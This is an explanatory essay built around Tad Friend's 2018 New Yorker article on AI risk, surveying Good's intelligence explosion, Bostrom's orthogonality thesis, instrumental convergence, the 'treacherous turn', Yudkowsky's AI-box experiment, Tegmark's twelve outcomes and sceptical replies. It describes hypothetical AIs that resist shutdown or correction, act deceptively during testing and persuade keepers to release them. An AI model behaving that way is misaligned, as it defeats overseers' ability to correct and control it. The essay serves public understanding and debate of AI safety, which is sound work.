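# Tad Friend's 2018 New Yorker article "How Frightened Should We Be of A.I.?"

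## The article and the debate it entered

"How Frightened Should We Be of A.I.?" is an article by the American journalist Tad Friend, published in The New Yorker in May 2018. Written for readers without a technical background, it surveys the hopes and fears people had about advanced artificial intelligence at the time. Friend has been a staff writer at the magazine since 1998 and writes its "Letter from California". Dartmouth's biographical note *Tad Friend* lists among his Silicon Valley subjects Elon Musk, the investor Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI.

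This summary draws on short excerpts of the article, not its full text. Friend opens with warnings from Musk, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, World Wide Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had died that March. He also cites two British mathematicians in the opening, Alan Turing in 1951 and I. J. Good in 1965. Friend contrasts artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), which does one kind of task such as playing chess or recognising faces, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. He reports the view that AGI's benefits might outweigh its risks, gives 2047 as the experts' date for AGI, and calls the assessments theoretical. He also distinguishes a slow takeoff, in which AI passes gradually from roughly human level to superintelligence, from a hard takeoff, in which it does so abruptly. Superintelligence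 means an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Friend places the danger more in a machine's autonomy than in malice.

### The vocabulary

Much of this vocabulary had already reached a large public. In early 2015 the blogger Tim Urban explained ANI, AGI and superintelligence in two long posts on his site Wait But Why. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI safe, responded in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015). He thought the posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the topic in a decade. He agreed with most of what Urban wrote, and his corrections help clarify what the terms do and do not imply.

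Urban had described each new narrow system as another brick in the road from ANI to AGI. Muehlhauser replied that many narrow methods, probably most, turn out to be dead ends, so a machine that wins at chess is weak evidence that a general one is near. He also distinguished the path to AGI from the path from AGI to superintelligence, which popular accounts tend to treat as one. He expected human engineers to do most of the work in the first stage, and self-improvement by the machine to matter mainly in the second. He noted that only a minority of surveyed experts expected the second stage to be very fast. His reservation about the most extreme version, in which a machine goes from human level to vastly superhuman in 90 minutes, was that much knowledge comes from interacting with the world, which often takes time.

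He illustrated the point about autonomy with a Predator drone. Nobody could write instructions for every combination of takeoff point, destination and wind, so the operator gives the drone a destination and it works out how to get there. The more varied the situations a system must handle, the more its designers have to give it a goal and leave the means to the machine. A badly specified goal can then cause harm even if nothing in the system is hostile. Alignment is the field's term for making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Muehlhauser added that most AI programs of 2015 did not pursue goals in this sense; Apple's assistant Siri, as far as he could tell, mostly followed a long list of rules. The fear was about a type of system that barely existed yet, which gives some support to the word "theoretical".

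### Turing's radio talk

Turing made his case to the public on 15 May 1951, in a talk called "Can Digital Computers Think?" on the BBC's Third Programme, a radio service for intellectually ambitious listeners. No recording survives. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, worked from the BBC's transcripts and discussed the talk alongside four others in the same series.

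Turing's argument starts from universality, the ability of a digital computer to replace any rival design of calculating machine, meaning any machine that takes in data and later prints out results. If real brains are a sort of machine, then a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. The conclusion depends mostly on the premise about brains, which Turing left as a condition. He added that the computers of 1951 were nothing like brains and that he did not know how to program one to behave like a brain, though he thought the process would resemble teaching. He thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that an examiner would have great difficulty telling it from a person.

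The standard objection came from Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who had written that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to perform. Douglas Hartree, who had opened the series ten days earlier, agreed with her that the machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Turing disagreed with her, granting that a machine does what we order but arguing that when we give the orders we need not know their consequences. His reply already contains the worry about autonomy, that a machine working perfectly may still surprise the people who programmed it.

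Turing said little about where this might lead. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his warning that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than we do. Even if people kept such machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", Turing thought that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". The harm he described is mostly to human pride, and he thought switching the machines off was at least conceivable as a safeguard. Martin Armstrong, who reviewed the talk for the BBC's weekly The Listener, disliked the idea of thinking machines because he held that it misused the word "think". Around the same time Turing gave another radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a BBC discussion programme where a panel of academics responded to the week's guest.

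### Good's intelligence explosion

Good supplied the mechanism that Turing's talk lacked. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", which is his best-known line.

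Good's first step, that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, is close to true by definition, since he included skill at machine design in what he meant by ultraintelligence. The definition does not guarantee that the improvements will continue at an explosive pace. A machine may design a better successor that finds the next improvement much harder, in which case progress slows. The results of later mathematical models of takeoff depend on how quickly this difficulty grows. Good wrote "unquestionably" without defending, in that passage, his assumption that difficulty would not slow progress. His definition is also more demanding than that of AGI, because a machine that merely matches people at most tasks would not qualify.

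Good saw promise as well as danger in the machine. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building it early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and meeting that condition is the whole problem of alignment. He had been blunter in 1959, when he wrote that an explosion of this kind could bring utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His forecasts were mixed. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which nobody did. But he also expected it to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and AI researchers came to rely on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn from data.

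The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" into the debate. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's passage at length and complained that Good had stopped short of its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He used "the Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over driving progress and people's existing models of the world stop working, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Some later writers, including Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, treat "singularity" and Good's "intelligence explosion" as synonyms, but the distinction is useful. The intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI, and the singularity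 is the supposed point after which the results escape human prediction or control.

### AI in the spring of 2018

Friend's readers had seen little of this. The impressive AI systems of the day played games. When Muehlhauser wrote in May 2015, computers reliably beat people at chess but not yet at the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and by the end of 2017 its successor AlphaZero had taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. These systems were still narrow. Computers were much weaker at language, and Muehlhauser had expected machine translation to stay below the level of a mid-level human translator for at least ten more years. The public had no chatbot that would take questions on any subject until OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In 2018, a general reader thinking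 about AGI therefore had to rely largely on arguments and on the standing of the people who were worried.

### Other surveys for general readers

Sceptics criticised that reliance on argument and standing. A year after Friend's article, Yorick Wilks, a veteran researcher on computers and language, gave a public lecture at Gresham College in London criticising *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-selling book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Musk, Gates and Hawking had all praised the book, but Wilks found it closer to science fiction than to technical or philosophical analysis. He advised readers of frightening articles about AI to ask first whether the author knows the technology. That is a fair question about a celebrity's warning, but a weaker objection to Turing's, since he had designed one of Britain's first computers. Wilks himself did not conclude that people should be sanguine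 about AI's potential for harm.

The New Yorker published long pieces on the same fears both before and after Friend's. Raffi Khatchadourian's "The Doomsday Invention", in November 2015, profiled Bostrom. Andrew Marantz's "Among the A.I. Doomsayers", in March 2024, portrayed a social circle in and around San Francisco made up of AI safety researchers, "rationalists", whose community grew up around online writing about reasoning, and effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers. One effective altruist called the 2024 article honest, balanced and even funny, and noted that it took no position on AI safety. Paul Crowley, who appears in it, objected that it focused on the people interviewed at the expense of their ideas. His objection has some force for profiles in general, because attaching an abstract argument to a person makes it more readable but can lead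 readers to judge the person instead. Friend's article surveys a range of positions, so its scope falls between Khatchadourian's profile of one thinker and Marantz's portrait of a social circle.

### How the press covered AI

Two studies of news coverage help show how typical Friend's question was. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) examined the more than three million articles The New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated how relevant the paragraph was to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

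Coverage of AI was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. But the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level, and worry about jobs also rose sharply. A 2015 article had already named Musk and Hawking as worried about AI, so the warnings that open Friend's article were familiar newspaper material by 2018.

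The trend in fear is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control in the whole period, and the researchers counted a mention if just one of three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about four in five of the marked paragraphs had been marked correctly. Fast and Horvitz also saw a similar rise when they trained a classifier on their data and ran it over Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, which supports the finding.

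Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied a much shorter period and a wider range of outlets. They collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the United States, Britain and India, published in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. A program labelled each of the 49,120 sentences about AI with the kinds of situation its words evoke. The verb "warn", for example, evokes a warning, with a speaker and a topic.

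| Measure | Six months before ChatGPT | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger-related situation | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related sentences in which AI is the source of the danger (two readers' counts) | 35% and 31% | 64% and 67.5% |

The volume of coverage grew a little over sixfold, although the study's abstract gives the increase as tenfold. The change in tone is clearest in the last row, which is based on two people's reading of 400 randomly chosen danger-related sentences. AI was the threat in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two thirds of those from after it. Fraud and other specific abuses explain part of the shift, but the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled. The researchers do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change, and they found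 articles through Google searches, which may have favoured recent ones.

The New York Times is missing from this second sample because it charges for access, so the two sets of figures don't form a single series. Friend's article falls in the gap between them, at what may have been a local peak in coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an analysis by Nguyen and Hekman, who found that coverage in quality English-language outlets declined after 2018 and suggested that year was the peak of a hype cycle. It was common for articles to open with a few famous names. Ryazanov and colleagues also cite work by Brennen and colleagues on thirty years of American and British reporting, in which the ten most-cited AI scholars received 70% of the space given to AI scholars.

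The question raised in AI coverage has since changed. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They identified three debates that organise how people talk about AI: whether engineers design its abilities or the abilities emerge from scale, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and how people should use it. The third debate centres on whether to slow AI development down or speed it up.

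## The case for alarm: Bostrom, Tegmark and MIRI

Much of the case for slowing AI development rests on an argument about goals, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated most carefully. He argues that we can infer little about a machine's goals from its intelligence. Resources and survival will usually help it achieve whatever goal it has, so a capable machine may resist correction. Human values are hard to specify, so the goal people give it may well be wrong. If the first such machine is powerful enough, people won't get a second chance to set the right goal.

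The standard illustration comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which he imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

### From a goal to loss of control

The example sounds absurd because we expect anything clever enough to take over the world to notice that paperclips are pointless. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, answered with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may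 be irrational, but he could still plan superbly. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He also left open whether some moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, since a machine might plan brilliantly without that kind of understanding.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, defended the thesis in a conversation with the neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris, which MIRI published in February 2018 as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”*. He argued that if a visitor from another dimension offered humanity a million dollars for every paperclip, people would soon get very good at making paperclips, and would still grow food and do research along the way. A machine that valued paperclips for their own sake could follow the same plans.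 He assumed only that a mind can plan well whatever its plans are for, and concluded only that such a machine is possible. Bostrom noted that his thesis leaves open how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal.

The next step in the argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that some goals are useful for almost any final aim. Bostrom discussed five: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The paperclip machine need not value its own existence, but it can expect more paperclips if it keeps running. Metal and energy would also help it make them. Bostrom added that human beings might threaten the machine and that they "certainly constitute physical resources".

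Giving a machine a modest goal may not stop it from acquiring more and more resources. Bostrom considered a machine with the goal of making just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them, because each count slightly raises the probability that there are 32. It could keep acquiring resources for these checks as long as it had no better use for them. The example assumes that the machine maximises its expected success and that extra effort has no relevant downside. Bostrom also thought that expansion might not benefit a machine that had poor technology or equally powerful rivals.

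The machine would have reason to resist correction, because if people switched it off or rewrote its goal, there would be fewer paperclips, which is a loss by its present standard. Yudkowsky quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this argument: "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead." A machine can also avoid correction by appearing not to need it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win. Good behaviour in testing would then be poor evidence of how the AI will behave later.

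This step requires a machine that knows people can switch it off, plans ahead, and does not value letting them do so for its own sake. Designers might be able to give it that value, and Yudkowsky thought that in principle they could build almost any kind of mind. Goal preservation is also harmful only when the goal is bad, and in 2003 Bostrom had used the same reasoning as a reassurance. He argued that a machine that starts out friendly will stay friendly, because losing its friendliness would defeat its present goal.

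Turing had thought of turning off the power as a safeguard, and Harris brought up a similar idea from the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who said he would unplug the machine or shoot it. Yudkowsky answered with an experiment he had run years before. He played an AI confined to a computer and talked by text chat with a man who was sure he could always keep it confined. Yudkowsky offered him $10 if he held out for a couple of hours, but the man let the AI out. A second man, who doubted that even a superintelligence could persuade him, did the same with $20 at stake. By agreement, nobody revealed what was said. Two volunteers and no transcript are weak evidence about how well a trained team would keep an AI confined, but the results suggest that people can misjudge what would persuade them.

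A separate part of the argument, that the machine's goal could be a bad one, rests on the difficulty of saying what we want. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined telling a machine to make us smile, and it paralyses our faces into permanent grins. If we forbid it to interfere with the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Ben Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher who leads an open-source project to build AGI, reviewed the book at length and thought such examples refuted only simple designs that give a machine an explicit quantity to maximise. He thought a system that absorbed human values through long contact with people might avoid the problem, although he granted that it could also learn the wrong lessons.

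Yudkowsky thought the difficulty lay in getting a machine to adopt the intended goal at all. As far as he knew, he had invented the paperclip example, and he disliked how popular retellings had changed it. In his version, nobody asks for paperclips. A laboratory tries and fails to give its machine a sensible goal, and the machine ends up pursuing something arbitrary and worthless, such as a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. Clearer instructions would not prevent this failure, though they would help Bostrom's programmers, who chose the wrong goal.

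Yudkowsky's own test task was to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world. The task raises no deep moral question, yet he thought it contained 90% of the work of alignment, "if not 99%". He drew his main evidence from evolution. Natural selection optimised humans for spreading their genes, but humans came to want hundreds of other things. He expected something similar from gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, which adjusts the network in small steps to improve its score. The analogy is a good reason to doubt that training a system towards a goal gives it that goal. But evolution is a single case, and it had no engineers checking the results and correcting the process.

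The last step in the argument is that the first failure might be final. In 2003 Bostrom thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rival and could block any interference with its top goal. In 2014 he wrote that trial and error seemed to have only a limited role in solving the problem of control. This step is the most demanding because it requires a machine to gain a decisive advantage before people notice and respond. Whether that happens depends on how fast AI improves and on whether other systems of similar strength exist. Without that advantage, the paperclip machine would cause a serious industrial accident that people could recover from.

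### *Superintelligence* and the problem of what to ask for

Goertzel found almost no large idea in *Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky had not already put forward, but he thought Bostrom had given those ideas the force of first-rate analytic philosophy. He accepted more of the argument than most of its critics did, agreeing that superintelligence is very likely possible, that people would struggle to predict it, and that a machine free to modify itself would probably drift from its original goals. But he did not agree that human extinction was the likely result. In his view, Bostrom shows that a superintelligence indifferent to people is possible and then writes as though it were probable, even though minds that people design and teach are not random draws from all possible minds. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on the orthogonality thesis alone, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky's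 claim about evolution and gradient descent, because that claim is about what training produces.

Other critics disagreed about what Bostrom had claimed. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputed that ethical behaviour is especially hard to implement in a machine. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* objected that Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims, since Bostrom never said that a generally intelligent machine would be easy to build or that intelligence could make it omnipotent. Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, called Bostrom's book seminal and complained that it was often mischaracterised.

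In 2003, Bostrom suggested that if nobody can write down what humans value, a superintelligence might be able to work it out. People could ask it to estimate how they would have judged an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. *Superintelligence* cautiously takes up a version of this idea, called "coherent extrapolated volition". The idea is appealing because designers would not have to settle ethics before switching the machine on. They could also avoid disasters caused by poorly worded requests, because the machine would look for the intention behind them.

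The proposal assumes a machine people can already trust. The machine has to aim to get the answer right, report it honestly and then act on it. A paperclip maximiser might be excellent at predicting what people would want on reflection, and could use that knowledge to tell them what they hoped to hear. Bostrom saw part of this problem, and warned that designers could not be complacent about the machine's first goal just because they had the option of deferring to it. The proposal therefore reduces the number of things designers must get right but does not eliminate them. Davis, who had a different worry, said he would feel safer with a superintelligence that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that decided the question for itself.

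Bostrom's practical advice seems to have changed between the two works. In 2003 he expected superintelligence to arrive eventually if it was feasible, and thought it could protect people from other dangers, such as war with advanced nanotechnology. He therefore advised building it with great care and as soon as possible. Goertzel read the 2014 book as a case for slowing down. He quoted a passage in which an international project keeps its scientists physically isolated from the rest of the world, and found it rather frightening.

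### MIRI in early 2018

Yudkowsky feared that building an aligned machine would take longer than building an unaligned one, though he did not think alignment was impossible. If a machine that people understand takes two years longer to build than one they don't, the careless builders will finish first, and no safe machine will exist to defend anyone from theirs. He called an arms race between companies or countries the smaller of two big problems, because it hardly matters who wins if none of the competitors knows how to build a safe machine. He said that people who worried mainly about bad actors misusing AI were looking in the wrong direction.

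Yudkowsky had also come to rely less on self-improvement, the core of Good's argument. AlphaZero had become superhuman at its games without redesigning itself in any deep way, and he concluded that an AI might become dangerous after much less self-improvement than he would have expected ten years earlier.

Yudkowsky also did not expect a clear warning. By his account, the physicist Enrico Fermi said that a sustained nuclear chain reaction was 50 years off, if possible at all, two years before he oversaw the first one. One of the Wright brothers was just as wrong about powered flight, also two years beforehand. Yudkowsky concluded that AGI could be two years away or 50, and that an expert's sense of how far off it is is little evidence of when it will arrive. These examples are hand-picked, and in other cases, including Good's, experts expected a breakthrough that did not come. Those cases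 make the timing more uncertain, which was Yudkowsky's point. He argued that anyone who wants to wait should be able to say what would make them start work and how long it would then take.

MIRI's response in 2018 was technical research. It had worked mainly on pure theory, and Yudkowsky said the wider field was becoming a little more practical as narrow AI improved. MIRI now needed engineers more than money, thanks mostly to donors who had invested early in cryptocurrency.

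### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, in 2014. His book *Life 3.0* (2017) makes the same argument about goals, and Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia* notes that he borrowed Bostrom's paperclip example to make it. "The real risk with artificial general intelligence isn't malice but competence," he wrote. Keating (2018), in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, found him more optimistic than Musk or Hawking, but just as sure that learning from mistakes would be too dangerous this time.

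Bostrom concentrated on how things go wrong, while Tegmark described twelve possible outcomes. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarised them for the institute. The table sorts them by who is in control. "Uploads" are minds copied from human brains onto computers.

| Outcome | Who is in control | Do humans survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | An AI that openly runs society by strict rules | Yes, and most approve |
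| Protector god | A hidden AI that lets people feel in charge | Yes |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI | Some, unhappily |
| Conquerors | An AI that sees people as a threat or a waste | No |
| Descendants | AIs that people regard as worthy heirs | No, but they exit gracefully |
| Gatekeeper | People, under an AI that only blocks rival superintelligences | Yes |
| Enslaved god | The people who confine a superintelligence | Yes |
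| 1984 | A human surveillance state that bans some AI research | Yes |
| Reversion | People who return to life without modern technology | Yes |
| Libertarian utopia | No single ruler; property rights keep the peace between people and machines | Yes |
| Egalitarian utopia | No single ruler; people, cyborgs and uploads share a world without property | Yes |
| Self-destruction | Nobody; war or another disaster comes first | No |

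Humans survive in nine of Tegmark's twelve outcomes, counting the zoo, but that fraction is not an estimate of the odds. The list includes no probabilities, and adding a thirteenth outcome would change the fraction without affecting the chance of survival. The list does show that survival and control are separate questions. Humans survive under an AI's rule in both the benevolent dictatorship and the zoo, and an "enslaved god" could serve good or bad masters. If the argument from goals succeeds, it shows that people would lose control. Predicting whether the machine would then kill people or keep them in a zoo requires further assumptions about what it pursues.

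Tegmark meant the list as a set of choices. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) urged people to ask what future they want instead of what will happen, and invited the public to vote on the outcomes. The page reports answers from 14,866 people, who chose to take part and so do not represent the public. Rose (2017), in *When Machines Run Amok*, understood the aim but thought the exercise seemed "divorced from reality" because Tegmark neither refuted nor championed most of the scenarios. This is a serious weakness if the book is meant to guide policy, since preferring one outcome is of little use without some idea of how to reach it.

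A critic in New Left Review compared the book to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an enormous stake should decide what we do. The critic also complained that Tegmark had more to say about the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work or what part they play in capitalism. The historian Yuval Noah Harari was more sympathetic in *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*, published in Gulf News. He thought Tegmark was probably right to think on a cosmic scale, but doubted that many readers, or any existing political system, would follow him.

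In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute has since announced an appeal against superintelligence, arguing that nobody knows how to control it. The institute still wants controllable AI tools that solve particular problems in fields such as health and energy. In the 2017 list, people deliberately stop superintelligence themselves in only two outcomes, the surveillance state and the return to a pre-technological life. A ban that preserved a free, modern society would be a third, but its supporters have to explain how governments could enforce it without moving towards a surveillance state.

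They can point to some public support. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, three quarters of whom wanted strong regulation of AI development. The institute campaigns for regulation and commissioned or ran the poll, so the poll's wording deserves extra scrutiny. In February 2026, responding to an ultimatum from the US Department of War, Tegmark said that people's safety and basic rights must not depend on a company's internal policy, and called on lawmakers to write red lines for AI into law.

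## The case for calm and the case for building

Two groups rejected the case for alarm. Sceptics doubted that advanced AI would be dangerous, or that it was near enough to worry about. Builders accepted some danger but wanted to go ahead because they expected great benefits and thought that whoever led the field could do most to make the technology safe. The builders made promises as well as arguments, and by 2026 outsiders could check how those promises had turned out.

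### One scale or many

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued that minds can't be ranked on a single scale. When people talk about "superintelligence", they tend to imagine such a scale, with small animals near the bottom, geniuses near the top and machines about to pass them. Kelly argued that if it existed, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus on it, and we can't. A squirrel remembers the exact location of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly expected artificial minds to be similarly uneven, better than people at some things and worse at others. He also thought that ordinary engineering trade-offs would stop any one machine from beating people at everything.

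Kelly is probably right that no single number captures intelligence, but the argument for alarm doesn't need one. It depends on whether a machine beats people at the skills that bring control over events, such as planning, persuasion, programming and research. Squirrels remember where they put acorns better than we do, yet they have no say in what we do with the forest. Kelly accepted that AIs would exceed us in many dimensions and gave no reason to exclude the skills that bring control. His point about trade-offs has also held up poorly, since a single language model now translates, programs and does mathematics, tasks that engineers once split among separate programs.

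His criticism of "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back, has held up better. Like Muehlhauser, he thought much knowledge has to come from experiments, which take time. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. This counts against a very fast takeoff, though less so in software, where a test may take seconds.

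Kelly also looked for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, and found exponential growth only in the resources going into it. He put this to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to match the human brain by about 2029. Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more effort, so the levels arrive at a steady rate. If he is right, difficulty grows about as fast as the means of overcoming it, a possibility Good did not address in 1965.

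### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), thought the fear of a machine takeover confused intelligence with motivation. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal itself comes from somewhere else. Humans like to dominate rivals and pile up resources because natural selection is a competition, but engineers don't need to build those desires into a machine.

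This is nearly Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but the two men drew opposite conclusions from it. Pinker concluded that a machine will not seek power unless somebody gives it that goal, while instrumental convergence implies that it may seek power anyway. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe also denied that the risk depends on malevolence, in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They worried that people might be unable to predict or reverse the results of a badly specified objective. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, compared humanity to an ant colony on a building site, which the builders destroy without hating ants. Pinker's argument applies to the malevolent machines of science fiction but not to harm done without malice.

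Pinker also called the stories about paperclip machines self-refuting. They assume that engineers brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume that an AI able to rewire brains would make elementary mistakes about what people meant. Pinker wrote that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence.

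The half of Pinker's argument about the AI conflicts with his own distinction between knowing and wanting. If the two are separate, a machine can understand exactly what people meant and still aim at something else. The half about the engineers is stronger. Pinker pointed out that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. He expected AI to follow the same course. It may, as long as the accidents are small enough to survive and study, but Dafoe and Russell worried about one too large for that.

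Pinker added that an AI without human cooperation would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". People have since provided a good deal of that cooperation. By 2026 companies were running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, and some agents had reached websites their instructions did not cover.

### The plausibility of true AI

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), Luciano Floridi, then a philosopher at Oxford, mocked both the people who expected superintelligence and those who set out to prove that machines can never think. He held that true AI is logically possible but "utterly implausible", because nobody has any idea how to engineer it and we barely understand our own brains. He gave little weight to the growth of computing power, since curves that start exponentially often flatten, and illustrated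 this with a joke from The Economist, which had calculated that turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years if trends continued.

Floridi granted that a superintelligence would put us in deep trouble if one appeared, but wrote that the same is true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's test, before 16 July 2018. The bet covered only three years, so its outcome could provide little evidence about the decades that concerned Bostrom.

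The best reply came from Dafoe and Russell, although they were answering the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, and treated "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon and so no threat. Russell had given that answer himself and was still worried. He and Dafoe recalled that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

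That is one well-chosen example, and many confident forecasts about AI have been wrong in the other direction. But uncertainty alone doesn't support Floridi's conclusion. He went from "we have no idea how to build it" to "concern about it is laughable", which follows only if people generally understand a technology long before they have it. Neural networks are a problem for that assumption, because engineers train them without knowing in detail how the finished system works.

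Floridi's positive view has held up better. He argued that machines outperform us at more and more tasks without understanding anything, as a dishwasher cleans plates without knowing what they are, and that the serious risk is people misusing them. *Should we be afraid of AI?*, which repeats much of the argument, gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to praise Hitler from the messages people sent it. Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, he later described AI as successful agency without intelligence. He meant this as a reason to put science fiction aside, but it gives limited comfort, because an agent that succeeds at the wrong task does the same damage whether or not it understands what it is doing.

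### Time to add safeguards

Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, thought the danger was possible, but argued in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) that every doomsday story depends on a long series of conditions. He quoted the engineer Alan Winfield, who listed five: people build human-level AI, it comes to understand itself fully, it makes itself superintelligent, it starts to consume resources, and we fail to shut it down. Shermer added that AI had developed more slowly than predicted, which left time to build in checks at each stage. Google's DeepMind had already worked on an off switch, the "big red button".

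This argument depends on how likely each of Winfield's conditions is, and Shermer gave no probabilities. If each condition has a 50% chance once the earlier ones hold, the probability of disaster is about 3%, but at 80% each it rises to about 33%. Even 3% would be a lot for a catastrophe on that scale. Some of the conditions may also be unnecessary, since a machine might do great harm without first redesigning itself. Shermer's remark that apocalyptic predictions have a success rate of zero is an even weaker argument, because if one had come true, nobody would have survived to record it.

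Torres replied to an article in which Shermer had made much the same case for Skeptic. Shermer had cited the writer Michael Chorost, who thought an AI couldn't want anything until it had feelings. Torres answered with a question from another researcher, Olle Häggström, who asked whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to hit its target. Torres relied on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to address timing, and calculated that a simulated human brain could do the work of a PhD in under five minutes. Kelly's point about experiments applies here, because the figure includes time spent thinking but not time spent waiting for results.

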